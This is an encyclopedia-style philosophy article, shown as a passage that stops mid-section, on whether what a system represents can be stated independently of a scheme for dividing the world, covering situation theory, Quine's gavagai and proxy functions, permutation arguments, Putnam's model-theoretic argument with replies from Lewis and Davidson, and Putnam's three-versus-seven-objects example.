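# Theory-relativity of representation: whether what a system represents can be stated without choosing how to divide the world

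## What it means to say that representation depends on a way of dividing the world

A representation is something that stands for something else. A map stands for a town, and on the usual view in cognitive science, a pattern of brain activity can stand for an object in front of the eyes. Philosophers have long asked what gives representations their meaning, but how people state that meaning is a less familiar question. To say what a map or a brain state represents, people have to mention objects, properties and relations, such as a station, a river or being north of something. The words they use belong to one way of dividing up the world, and there are others. The theory-relativity thesis is that nobody can state what a system represents except relative to some such division. Some philosophers regard this as a harmless fact about description, while others conclude that, apart from a chosen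 division, the system represents nothing.

The twentieth-century American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam did the most to develop this problem. It is easiest to state in the vocabulary of situation theory, a mathematical theory of information that the logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry began building around 1980.

### Vehicle and content

In a tourist map of a town, the vehicle is the printed sheet of paper, and the content is what its lines represent, for instance that the station is north of the river. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defines a vehicle as a physically realized state or structure that bears content. On her definition, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it is accurate. If the town moves its station to the south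 bank, the map no longer meets that condition and misrepresents the town.

Egan separates vehicle from content with the example of an adding machine. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into numerals, which are the vehicles. A second mapping gives the numerals content by assigning numbers to them. When the machine enters the states that stand for 2 and 3, physical causes push it into the state that stands for 5. They would produce the same change even if nobody had assigned any numbers.

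The theory-relativity thesis concerns how content is assigned to representations. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes the question of what content a given representation has from the question of what makes something a representation at all. In his example, many researchers believe that the activity of place cells (neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region) represents places and not days of the week. This may be a plain finding about the brain, but it uses the category "place", and someone had to decide what counts as one place and where the next begins.

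### Schemes of individuation

In *Situations and Attitudes*, Barwise and Perry (1983) start situation theory from the observation that no two situations an animal meets are quite alike, so the animal can cope only by detecting what recurs. They call the things that recur uniformities. These include individuals, since the same dog turns up on Monday and on Tuesday, as well as properties, relations, places and times. A situation is a limited part of reality in which individuals have properties and stand in relations at some place and time.

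Different creatures respond to different uniformities. Barwise and Perry describe a dog, Molly, who wags her tail at the voice of anyone in the family and barks at everyone else. They suggest that, for Molly, people have one of two opposite properties, "pro" and "con". A visiting Martian might "rip reality apart at entirely different seams" and have trouble noticing humans at all.

Later situation theorists call such a way of dividing things a scheme of individuation. Akman, in *Situational Semantics*, draws on Keith Devlin's book *Logic and Information* (1991) to explain it as a way of carving the world into uniformities. Schemes can differ even among people. Devlin and Rosenberg (2006), in *Information in the Study of Human Interaction*, point out that Russians discriminate two colors where Americans see shades of a single one, blue. According to Lee (2011), in *Situation Theory*, a survey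 of the field, situation theorists usually take a scheme as given rather than argue for it, whether it is an agent's own classification of its surroundings or one that belongs to a theory.

Why they need one at all becomes clear from their unit of information, the infon. Devlin coined the word by analogy with the particles of physics. An infon has the form

⟨⟨R, a₁, …, aₙ, p⟩⟩

where R is a relation with n places, a₁ to aₙ are objects that can fill those places, and p is the polarity: 1 if the objects stand in the relation, 0 if they do not. One item of the tourist map's content is then

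⟨⟨north-of, station, river, 1⟩⟩.

A situation either supports an infon or does not, and an infon is not true or false apart from a situation. The situation in the town as a whole supports the infon about the station, but the situation inside a bakery on the high street supports neither that infon nor its opposite, because the facts inside the bakery don't determine which one holds.

Writing down an infon requires a scheme. R must be a relation, which has a fixed number of places and, as Lee explains, conditions on what may fill each of them. For example, only certain kinds of thing can be a thief. Until we know which relations there are, we don't know how many further entries the infon should have. The objects also depend on the scheme. One scheme may count a river as a single thing from source to sea, while another counts each reach between two bridges as a separate thing. Under a scheme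 that recognizes only the reaches, there is no infon about the river as a whole, true or false. The remaining entry is the polarity, a 1 or 0 that means nothing without a relation and objects.

According to Lee, there is a space of issues relative to a scheme, and parts of the world determine how those issues are resolved. For example, suppose a scheme has two objects and one two-place relation that can hold from any object to any object, including itself. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 issues and, with two polarities for each issue, eight infons. Adding a third object gives nine issues. Someone choosing a scheme can add as many issues as they like, but can't choose how any of them is resolved.

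### Whose scheme?

If a report of content needs a scheme for dividing the world, it matters whose scheme it is. On one view, it is the theorist's. Devlin and Rosenberg describe situation theory's individuals, relations and types as inventions of an outside theorist that idealize what the agents' own ways of dividing the world have in common. When Alice tells Bob that her car is dirty, their concepts of a car and of dirt need not be identical, but they have to overlap enough, and the theorist's "car" represents the overlap.

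Martínez objects to accounts of representation in which scientists decide the conditions under which a brain state counts as accurate. Such an account, he says, explains only what the state represents for cognitive scientists, when the aim was to explain what it represents for the system that has it. Much the same objection applies to making representation depend on a scheme for dividing the world.

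So perhaps the scheme should belong to the represented system. Devlin and Rosenberg partly take this approach too, since they list as individuals whatever the agent individuates or at least discriminates by its behavior. But discriminating requires less than individuating. Molly's barking separates two groups of people, but it doesn't show whether she is dividing up people, voices, or occasions for barking. Anyone who wants to say which must describe her scheme in words that come from their own scheme. An animal may also have more than one scheme. In *Perspectives*, a doctoral thesis in situation theory, Jerry Seligman treats individuation as seeing the world from a perspective, and his account includes the ability to shift between perspectives.

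The remaining candidate for settling the division is the world itself. If reality comes already divided, nobody has to choose, and the right report of a content is the one that follows the real divisions. Barwise and Perry lean both ways on this. In their preface they warn that a theory's categories may "cut across the grain of actual phenomena" and so create artificial problems, which suggests that the world has divisions of its own. Yet in their opening chapter they allow that breaking a situation into objects with properties may do some violence to the way things really are. They insist throughout that reality exists independently of any organism, but they think the structure it displays to an organism also reflects the organism. The first remark implies that a scheme can divide the world wrongly, while the second raises the possibility that no division into objects is quite right.

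### Three readings of the thesis

Much of the disagreement about theory-relativity comes from confusing three claims of very different strength, which the example of a frog can help separate. Some state inside the frog makes it shoot out its tongue when a fly goes past. Philosophers who ground content in biological function have at various times said that this state represents "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing", as Egan recounts. She adds two stranger candidates in the style of Quine: a fly stage (a brief temporal slice of a fly) and an undetached part of a fly.

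On the weak reading, anyone who states what a system represents must use some way of dividing the world. Someone who says that a frog represents a fly, for example, is using a scheme that includes flies. There could still be one right answer about what the frog represents.

On the middle reading, several schemes also give equally correct statements, and nothing favors one scheme over the others. Someone who answers "fly" and someone who answers "fly stage" are then both right.

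The strong reading is that there is no fact about what a system represents apart from a scheme for dividing the world, so without such a scheme, the question of what the frog's state is about has no answer.

None of these is relativism about truth, the view that the same claim can be true for one person and false for another. Suppose an American says that two cars are the same color and a Russian says that they are not. A relativist about truth may see one claim with two truth values. On the theory-relativity thesis, there are two claims, because "same color" picks out a different relation in each scheme. The paint determines whether each claim is true, and the answer is the same for everyone.

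The thesis is also distinct from the view that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people observe depends on the theories they already hold. A vet looking at an X-ray sees that a dog's leg is broken, while the dog's owner sees gray smudges, but with training the owner could learn to see the break. Theory-relativity would remain a problem even for an observer with a complete record of the frog, its ancestors and its pond, because "fly" and "fly stage" would both still be available as descriptions of what the state represents.

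Ordinary context-dependence is easier to set aside. Barwise and Perry note that when two people quarrel and each says "I am right, you are wrong", they use the same sentence to make opposite claims. The variation disappears once we specify who is speaking to whom. Both speakers divide the world in the same way, into people who are right or wrong about something.

### The main argument

The case for the thesis has three premises.

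1. Every statement of what a system represents names items under some scheme.
2. For any system, different schemes yield statements that fit its use and behavior equally well.
3. Nothing further selects one scheme.

Therefore, nobody can state what the system represents independently of a scheme.

Taken literally, the conclusion follows from premise 1 alone, because a statement that names items under a scheme depends on that scheme. This is the weak reading, and it establishes little. Nobody can state the length of a table without using a unit, but it does not follow that tables have no length until someone picks one, or that their length is arbitrary. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to show that the choice of scheme, unlike the choice between feet and meters, makes a difference, and that nothing settles which scheme to choose. If they hold, the middle reading follows.

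Premise 1 may not hold on every theory of content. It looks undeniable if content consists of infons, since an infon has places for a relation and its objects. But the older tradition that situation theory was meant to replace identifies the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which the sentence is true. Such a set has no places for objects or relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* treats sets of this kind as the right level of abstraction for most work on meaning in linguistics.

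Premise 1 still holds, because it concerns statements of content, and stating which set of worlds one has in mind requires describing them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made the best-known early attempt to measure content in this tradition. Lee reports that, in their approach, a complete description of a world settles every issue relative to a formal language, and a formal language has its own names and predicates. Brian Cantwell Smith's account of registration poses a more serious challenge, because it holds that a system can take in the world without first dividing it into objects. If he is right, some contents involve no items to name.

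The possible-worlds view is a bigger problem for premise 2. There is a fly in front of the frog exactly when there is a fly stage there. So "there is a fly" and "there is a fly stage" are true in the same possible worlds, which on this view means they have the same content and are not rival answers. Defenders of the argument therefore need either an account of content that distinguishes the two, or rival answers that differ in truth value in some possible world.

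Egan's other candidates are clearly different contents. Suppose a frog shoots out its tongue at a passing lead pellet. If its state represents small dark moving things, the frog has made no mistake, but if the state represents flies, or food, it has. Because these candidates differ on when the frog is in error, facts about its evolution or anatomy might settle which is right. This makes premise 2 harder to defend, since further facts might eliminate the rivals that plainly differ, while the rivals that are hardest to eliminate differ so little that an opponent can dismiss them as notation. Quine's proxy functions, one-to-one mappings from a theory's objects to substitutes, are a general recipe for rivals that are hard to eliminate. Putnam's case of a world that one person counts as having three objects, and another as having seven, is meant to make the difference between such rivals harder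 to dismiss.

Egan thinks the purposes of whoever is explaining the frog's state select its content. A scientist who wants to explain the frog's role in its environment will probably say "fly", while one who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". "Fly" beats "fly stage" because scientists write their theories in public language, which sorts the world into flies rather than fly stages. Because content varies with the inquirer's purposes, two laboratories could give the same state of the same frog different contents without either being wrong. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan accepts the consequence that the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none. Premise 3 should therefore say that nothing selects a scheme apart from the purposes of the person making the statement. Egan's view supports that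 version of the premise, and opponents must look for another selector in causes, biological functions, internal structure or divisions in the world itself.

Even if all three premises hold, the strong reading follows only if we also assume that what nothing selects is not a fact. If "selects" refers to evidence, this assumption is false as a general principle. No evidence will ever reveal how many leaves a certain oak had on the day Caesar died, but it had a definite number. The assumption is much more plausible if "nothing selects" means that nothing in the world, known or unknown, favors one scheme over another. But premise 3 must then be read the same way, which makes it far harder to defend, because it now rules out selectors that nobody has thought of yet. Quine recognized this difference. He held that when two physical theories fit all possible evidence, one may still be true and the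 other false, but that when two accounts of what a speaker's words refer to fit all the physical facts, there is nothing for either to be right about. Critics have disputed ever since whether he was entitled to treat the two cases differently.

The step has a second gap, which would remain even if Quine were right about reference. If nothing selects one scheme, a statement of content might still be correct without one. The frog's state might represent both the fly and the fly stage. Or its content might be whatever stays the same under every acceptable scheme, as the ratio between two lengths is the same in feet and in meters. Defenders of the strong reading would have to show that what the acceptable schemes share is too little to count as content.

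## Reinterpreting every word while keeping every sentence true

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. Speakers agree when a rabbit is present and disagree when there isn't one. But undetached parts of a rabbit and temporal stages of a rabbit are present exactly when a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't distinguish them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

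The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If speakers say yes, "gavagai" apparently doesn't mean "rabbit part", since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replies that she first has to know which of their expressions means "is the same as". The one she is using may mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", in which case "yes" is the right answer even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". She can therefore keep a rival translation of "gavagai" by adjusting her translation of another expression.

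Premise 2 of the main argument holds that, for any system, different schemes yield statements that fit its use and behavior equally well. "Gavagai" seems to be an example, but it doesn't show that there are rivals in every case, because someone has to work out each adjustment by hand, and that might not always be possible. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) says this helps explain why Quine all but dropped "gavagai" in favor of a mechanical procedure that turns one interpretation of any language into rival ones.

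### The permutation result

An interpretation of a language starts with a domain, the collection of objects that the language is about. It assigns each name an object and each one-place predicate the set of objects that the predicate applies to. It assigns each two-place predicate, such as "is north of", a set of ordered pairs.

A permutation of the domain is a function π that sends every object to an object in the domain, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves no object out. Given an interpretation and a permutation, we can build a new interpretation by two rules:

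- If a name referred to a, it now refers to π(a).
- If a predicate applied to a₁, …, aₙ in that order, it now applies to π(a₁), …, π(aₙ) in that order, and to nothing else.

The result is that every sentence of the language has the same truth value under both interpretations.

Suppose a town contains only three objects: from north to south, the station, the river and the bakery. The language has one name, "Central", which refers to the station. It has one predicate for a property, "is wet", which applies only to the river, and one for a relation, "is north of". Let π send the station to the river, the river to the bakery, and the bakery to the station.

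| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Central" | the station | the river |
| "is wet" | the river | the bakery |
| "is north of" | station–river, station–bakery, river–bakery | river–bakery, river–station, bakery–station |

"Central is wet" is false on the ordinary interpretation because "Central" refers to the station, which is dry. It is also false on the permuted interpretation, where "Central" refers to the river and "is wet" applies only to the bakery. "Central is north of something wet" is true on the ordinary interpretation because the station is north of the river, which is wet. It is also true on the permuted one, where "is north of" applies to the river and the bakery, in that order. "Something is north of Central" is false on both, since no pair in the middle column ends with the station and no pair in the right-hand column ends with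 the river.

The same reasoning works for any language of this kind. When a name is reassigned to a new object, the predicates are reassigned to match, so a sentence that applies a predicate to names keeps its truth value. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" do too, because each object is the substitute for exactly one object, and a substitute meets a condition now exactly when the object it replaced met it before.

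Logicians call two such interpretations isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure and differ only in which objects occupy which positions. There are usually many of them. Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, so the ordinary interpretation of the town's language has five alternatives. With twenty objects, it would have more than two quintillion. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) traces arguments from permutation back to Gottlob Frege in 1893, long before Quine.

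Quine's proxy functions work in the same way, except that the substitutes need not belong to the original domain. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's rule that where "Px" meant that x is a P, it now means that x is f of a P, where f is the proxy function. One of Quine's examples takes each physical object to its cosmic complement, which is the rest of the physical universe. "Rabbit" then applies to every universe-minus-a-rabbit, and all the sentences we accepted about rabbits remain true. However, the procedure can't turn "rabbit" into "undetached rabbit part" because, as Nimtz notes, a rabbit has many parts, so no one-to-one function takes the rabbits to all of them.

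### Truth in every possible world

Nimtz argues that an adequate interpretation must give the conditions under which a sentence is true, not just its current truth value, because people accept "It's raining" on some days and reject it on others. The lists in the table don't give these conditions, so we can't use them to work out whether "Central is north of something wet" would be true if it rained on the bakery.

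In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam shows how to close the gap, using the example sentence "A cat is on a mat". He introduces two artificial predicates, "cat*" and "mat*", which apply to different things in different possible worlds.

| Possible worlds where | Cats* are | Mats* are |
|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
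| no cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

Compare "A cat is on a mat" with "A cat* is on a mat*". In worlds of the top row, both are true, the second because a cherry is on a tree. In the middle row, "cat*" refers to cats and "mat*" to mats, so the sentences are equivalent. In the bottom row, both are false, the second because cherries are never on quarks. The two sentences therefore have the same truth value in every possible world. The actual world belongs in the top row, so we can interpret "cat" as referring to cherries and "mat" to trees without changing the conditions under which "A cat is on a mat" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) explains that all the predicates of a language can be reassigned in a similar way. One method is to choose a permutation for each possible world separately.

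Button describes an objection to this last step by the philosopher Vann McGee. Many philosophers think that a name is rigid: it refers to the same object in every possible world where that object exists. When we wonder whether London might have been smaller, we are wondering about London, not about whatever would have been called "London". If we choose a new permutation for each world, "London" may refer to Mount Everest in one world and to the Moon in another. Using the same permutation for every world would keep the name's referent the same, but this fails in a world that contains London without Everest.

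Reynolds describes a function that allows for worlds where Everest doesn't exist. In worlds where London, Everest and the Moon all exist, it sends London to Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London. In all other worlds, it sends each thing to itself. Under this reinterpretation, "London is foggy" still has the right truth value in every possible world, but "London" isn't rigid, because it refers to Everest in some worlds and to London in others. A defender of the permutation can reply that rigidity is a claim about what names refer to, which is what is in dispute. This reply works well enough for "London is foggy", but it is less convincing for "There is a city here that might never have had fog". The truth of that sentence depends on what the same object is like in different possible worlds, and a function that changes between worlds can send that object to different things.

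### Reference relative to a language

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine concluded from the proxy functions that it makes no sense to say absolutely what the terms of a language refer to. We can only say how to translate them into a background language, whose terms we use without question. If someone asks whether a speaker's "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their cosmic complements, we can answer "rabbits", but only by relying on our own use of the word.

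This can lead to a regress. If the terms of the first language refer only relative to a background language, then the terms of the background language need a further background language, and so on. Quine compared this to position in space. We can say where a thing is only relative to a set of coordinates, and to say where those coordinates are, we need more coordinates. In practice we stop by pointing at something. With reference, Quine said, we stop at our mother tongue and take its words at face value.

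People do take their mother tongue at face value, but that doesn't make its terms any more determinate. Taking "rabbit" at face value amounts to accepting that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and that sentence is true under every permutation because the interpretations of "refers" and "rabbits" change together. Quine accepted that the indeterminacy begins in one's own language.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who developed Quine's ideas about meaning, agreed that reference is indeterminate in this way, or "inscrutable", but denied that it is relative to anything. *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo* (González Hernández, 2024) sets out Davidson's 1979 argument. To say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits relative to one choice, and to something else relative to another, we need a word "refers" that picks out one relation and not its permuted alternatives. If reference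 is inscrutable in every language, nobody has such a word. The relativist therefore has to fix reference in the background language to say that it varies in the other, which the permutation result was supposed to show is impossible.

González Hernández defends Quine by reading inscrutability as a purely negative thesis, which rules out only an absolute answer to the question of what there is. On this reading, someone can still adopt an ontology without claiming that it excludes the alternatives. This may well be what Quine meant, but it makes relativity a much weaker doctrine, since it no longer implies of any two theories that they are about different objects.

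*Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) explains that for Davidson, reference is a theoretical construct whose only job is to help state the conditions under which whole sentences are true. Suppose that "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend and that "runs" is true of anyone who is the best friend of a runner. If no two people share a best friend, "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs, just as it is on the usual theory, where "Asa" refers to Asa. Since both theories do that job equally well, Davidson concluded that there is no fact about which has the references right. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

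If Davidson is right, the permutation result doesn't support the strong reading of the theory-relativity thesis, which says there is no fact about what is represented apart from a scheme. The content of a sentence would be what all the acceptable interpretations share, namely its truth conditions, so it wouldn't depend on which interpretation we pick.

Davidson may not have been entitled to the permutation. His argument assumes what Henry Jackman calls the Permutation Principle, that if a theory of a speaker's language fits all the relevant evidence, so does any permutation of it. This is premise 2 applied to language, and Jackman argues that Davidson's method of interpreting speakers doesn't force anyone to accept it. Williams raises a more specific difficulty in *Permutations and Foster Problems*. The permuted theory directly yields only a roundabout equivalent of "'Asa runs' is true if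 and only if Asa runs", one that mentions best friends, and we need additional information to derive the ordinary version from it. But if a theory of meaning may draw freely on additional information, it can also yield "'Asa runs' is true if and only if Asa runs and 7 is prime", which is true but plainly doesn't give the meaning of the sentence. This is a version of John Foster's older objection to Davidson. A restriction on additional information strict enough to block the sentence about 7 may also rule out the permuted theory.

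### Can use rule out the substitutes?

Nimtz accepts, for the sake of argument, Quine's and Davidson's view that only the use of language determines what words refer to, but he argues that use includes more than they supposed. An assertion of "It's raining" depends on the speaker's situation, while an assertion of "Tigers are carnivores" doesn't. An observer can tell the difference because people stop saying "It's raining" when the weather changes. Suppose a proxy function replaces every physical object with a sequence of numbers. No speaker is ever in a situation that contains a sequence of numbers, so on Nimtz's view the new interpretation no longer connects "It's raining" to the speaker's situation and misdescribes how people use the sentence.

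The same goes for smaller regions. Someone who shouts "A tiger!" and runs is responding to the part of the scene the tiger occupies, not the whole clearing. Nimtz infers that an acceptable substitute must always occupy the same region as the original or lie within it. This rules out cherries and cosmic complements, but not the tiger's surface or center of gravity. A further requirement, that a predicate should apply to things of one kind, rules out mixed sets, such as one containing one tiger's whisker and another tiger's center of gravity.

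Quine's answer was that people learn to connect whole sentences with what they see, and that reinterpreting the words leaves those connections unchanged. The numerical interpretation makes "It's raining" true in exactly the situations where it is raining, so a change in the weather will still stop people from saying it. To get his result, Nimtz has to assume that when an utterance depends on a situation, its words refer to things in that situation. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how reference works, and we don't discover it by watching what speakers do. Nimtz has shown that anyone who accepts this modest link between reference and surroundings can rule out the most extravagant rival interpretations.

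Reynolds argues that permuted translations are poor by Quine's own standards, because different evidence bears on the two sentences and they have different logical consequences. Suppose again that Everest is the substitute for London. The permuted translation of "London is foggy" is then roughly "Everest is the substitute for a foggy thing". If Reynolds received overwhelming evidence that Everest had never existed, he would still accept "London is foggy" but stop accepting the translation. He would also draw conclusions from the translation that he wouldn't draw from the original, such as that there is a substitute for London.

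Quine could say that the bad translation is irrelevant, because the speaker's sentence and habits haven't changed, only our description of what the words refer to. Reynolds concedes that a mismatch in inferences doesn't prove the reference scheme wrong. But he points out that Quine then needs evidence about reference to differ from evidence about translation, and it is hard to see how it could for someone who holds that evidence bears only on whole sentences.

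Physics may also limit the procedure, because a proxy function assigns each object its own substitute and so applies only to distinct objects. Some philosophers doubt that the two electrons in a helium atom are distinct individuals in the required sense. If they aren't, a proxy function can't assign each of them a substitute, although it could still reassign the cats and the cherries.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

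Putnam used results of this kind to argue against a form of realism on which the world is largely independent of our minds, truth is a correspondence between words and things, and even an ideal theory might be radically false. An ideal theory, in this sense, predicts every observation correctly and is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. According to Button, Putnam first presented the full argument in December 1976.

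Putnam's argument starts with an ideal theory, which must at least be consistent. By the completeness theorem of mathematical logic, any consistent theory in a language like ours has an interpretation in the natural numbers that makes all of it true. If the world contains enough things, we can replace each number with a different thing and get an interpretation that makes the theory true of the world. A realist who thinks the theory might still be false has to say that this isn't the intended interpretation. Putnam then asks what makes an interpretation the intended one. Making everything we believe true can't be enough, because this interpretation already does that.

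Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the trouble to taking a natural idea about naming too far. A detective can use "Jack the Ripper" to name whoever fits a certain description, because the other words in the description already refer to things. But if we introduce every word in the language at once, so that all of them refer to whatever would make our total theory true, almost any world will supply suitable referents for almost any theory. The only exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that are inconsistent. Lewis notes that the theory doesn't even have to be ideal. He concludes that something besides our theory must constrain reference.

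The obvious way to rule out such interpretations is to appeal to causes. Cats, not cherries, usually prompt people to say "cat", so an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries seems to leave out the causal facts. Putnam notoriously replied that the claim that words refer to what causes their use is just more theory. If we add it to our total theory, some interpretation will make the enlarged theory true as well, because we can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with "cat". On that interpretation, "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is still true, but "cats" refers to cherries and "cause" refers to some artificial relation.

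Lewis answers that the causal theorist requires words to actually refer to what causes their use. It isn't enough for an interpretation to make the sentence "Words refer to what causes their use" true. Lewis credits the philosopher Michael Devitt with making the point before him. Suppose a club requires its members to wear hats, and a bareheaded member decides to use "hat" to mean hair. He can now truly say "I am wearing a hat", but he is still breaking the rule.

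Putnam considered it question-begging to assume that the realist's word "causes" refers to causation. Lewis grants that the realist can't win an argument on those terms, because whatever constraint the realist names, Putnam can ask what fixes the reference of the words used to name it, and he can ask again after every answer. But the realist's account may still be correct, and its words may have determinate reference because of the very constraint they describe. Reynolds makes the related complaint that reinterpreting an opponent's objections may fend them off but won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think the reinterpretation is as good as the original.

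Michael Resnik gave the reply a more technical basis in 1987. Putnam argues that because an interpretation makes the whole theory true, it meets every condition we could impose. This would follow if every condition on interpretations corresponded to some sentence of the theory, but Resnik pointed out that some do not. For example, we might require the interpretation to make every sentence of the theory true. No sentence of the theory can express this condition, because Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language.

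Both sides cite a case from set theory. The standard axioms imply that there are too many real numbers to put in an infinite list. Yet a theorem by Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem shows that the axioms, if consistent, have an interpretation whose entire domain fits in such a list. Lewis's supporters say this interpretation makes "The real numbers cannot be listed" true only by changing what it means. Putnam concluded instead that the axioms don't settle what "set" means. Timothy Bays, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, replied that someone who restricts the intended interpretations of set theory is describing those interpretations, not adding more sentences for Putnam to reinterpret.

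According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now side with Lewis and Resnik, though whether later defenses succeed is an open question. Barry Taylor defended the "just more theory" reply at length in 2006, and Button did so in 2013. Button argues that a realist who takes seriously the possibility that even our best theory is radically false must also take seriously the possibility that our words don't refer to anything in particular. He argues that this second possibility is incoherent, which is supposed to count against realism. Button stresses that Putnam never believed that reference is indeterminate and used the idea only to reduce his opponents' view to absurdity.

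Lewis thought that reference is determinate because something in the world constrains it. Putnam thought that the realist couldn't explain how it is determinate, and blamed realism. Neither held that interpreting "cat" as referring to cherries is as correct as interpreting it as referring to cats, so even a successful defense of Putnam wouldn't establish the theory-relativity thesis.

In 2015 Putnam gave up the argument, writing of the paper that had introduced it, "'Realism and Reason' was wrong." He now agreed that a theory could be ideal as far as anyone can tell and still be false, and he retracted the claim that truth is what we would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions. The retraction doesn't affect the permutation result, which is mathematical.

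### What a permutation cannot change

A permutation doesn't change the number of objects, so the town has three things in it under both interpretations. Two names that refer to the same object before the permutation still refer to the same object as each other afterward. Words such as "not", "every" and "is identical to" also keep their meanings, which is why some logicians use permutations to define logical notions. The pattern in which the predicates apply stays the same, and in Putnam's version so do the truth conditions of sentences like "A cat is on a mat".

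How much this helps premise 2 depends on what content is. If contents are sets of possible worlds, a whole sentence keeps its content under a permutation, just as "fly" and "fly stage" came to the same thing. If content consists of infons, situation theory's units of information, it doesn't. On the ordinary interpretation, "Central is not wet" gives us

⟨⟨wet, station, 0⟩⟩

and on the permuted one it gives us

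⟨⟨wet*, river, 0⟩⟩

where wet* is the property that "is wet" now stands for. The first is about a station and the second is about a river, so nobody could call them the same item of information. This is more than "gavagai" achieved with its rabbits and rabbit stages.

Wilder rivals, however, are easier to rule out. All the rivals fit use equally well if use consists only of which whole sentences people accept in which circumstances. If it also includes what people are looking at or running from, the interpretations involving cherries and numbers become hard to defend. A defender who insists on the narrower notion of use faces the same problem with premise 3, the claim that nothing further selects a scheme. Lewis's reply applies to that premise, since a constraint can select an interpretation whether or not anyone can state the constraint in words Putnam would accept. Yet the constraints that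 rule out the cherries tend not to rule out closer rivals. Nimtz's requirements on location don't exclude the tiger's surface, and Lewis, who proposes that some things are by nature better suited to being referred to than others, admits in a footnote that rabbit stages seem only a little worse suited than rabbits, if at all.

The procedure also requires a representation with separate parts. A language has names and predicates, and a change in one can make up for a change in another. A map has separate symbols, so the procedure may work on it too. The state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue has no obvious parts of this kind. We can still permute the words in our own report, "There is a fly in front of the frog", and get a strange sentence that is true in the same circumstances. But no part of the frog's state need correspond to the word "fly", so the strange sentence may just be another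 way of stating the same condition. Premise 2 therefore needs a different kind of support for creatures like the frog.

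## Counting the same things differently: when two descriptions say the same

A permutation swaps objects for one another but never changes how many there are. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam gives a case in which the number itself is in dispute. He asks us to imagine a tiny world that contains three individuals, a, b and c, none of which has parts. One speaker, whom he names after Carnap, says that this world contains three objects. Another, the "Polish logician", believes that any two things have a sum, which is a further thing with both of them as parts. She counts seven objects:

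a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c.

Her theory of parts and wholes is called mereology, and Putnam's label alludes to its Polish founder, Stanisław Leśniewski. In *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, Marvan (2016) calls the two speakers the atomist and the mereologist. He gives the general rule that where the atomist counts n objects, the mereologist counts 2ⁿ − 1, so ten individuals give her 1,023 objects. Each of her objects consists of one or more of the individuals. There are 2ⁿ ways to select from n individuals, including selecting none, which we subtract because it doesn't give an object.

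Putnam held that neither speaker is wrong, because the question of how many objects there are has no answer until someone settles how to use "object" and "exist". Once that is settled, only one answer is correct. The atomist is right to say three and would be wrong to say four. Putnam called this conceptual relativity, the view that people can correctly describe one situation with different lists of objects. Premise 2 of the main argument says that different schemes fit equally well. The two ways of counting are a more credible example of this than cats and cherries, because both speakers use "a" for the same thing and are looking at the same place.

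A realist may say that there is one world, which people slice in different ways, like dough under different cookie cutters. *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen, 2001) reports that Putnam responds by asking what the parts of the dough are. A realist who lists all seven pieces has given the mereologist's answer, not a neutral description.

### Translating in both directions

Putnam claims that the two speakers don't contradict each other, though they seem to. His claim depends on translating what each speaker says into the other's language.

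Translating the atomist is easy, because the mereologist has a word, "simple", for things without parts. She only has to insert it wherever the atomist says "there is" or "every":

- "There is an x such that …" becomes "There is a simple x such that …"
- "Every x is such that …" becomes "Every simple x is such that …"

"There are exactly three objects" then becomes "There are exactly three simple objects", which the mereologist accepts.

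Translating the mereologist's claims is harder, because the atomist doesn't believe in sums. But the atomist can talk about several things at once, and can replace each reference to an object with a reference to the individuals that make it up.

| The mereologist's sentence | The atomist's translation |
|---|---|
| There is an object such that … | There are one or more objects such that … |
| x is a part of y | The xs are some but not all of the ys |
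| x is at least partly red | At least one of the xs is red |
| There are exactly seven objects | There are exactly seven ways to choose one or more objects |

Suppose that a is red all over, b is black all over, and c is white. The mereologist says that something is partly red and partly black, namely a+b. The atomist denies that there is any such object. But Marvan explains that the atomist can translate the mereologist's sentence as "There is a red object and a different object that is black", a sentence nobody disputes.

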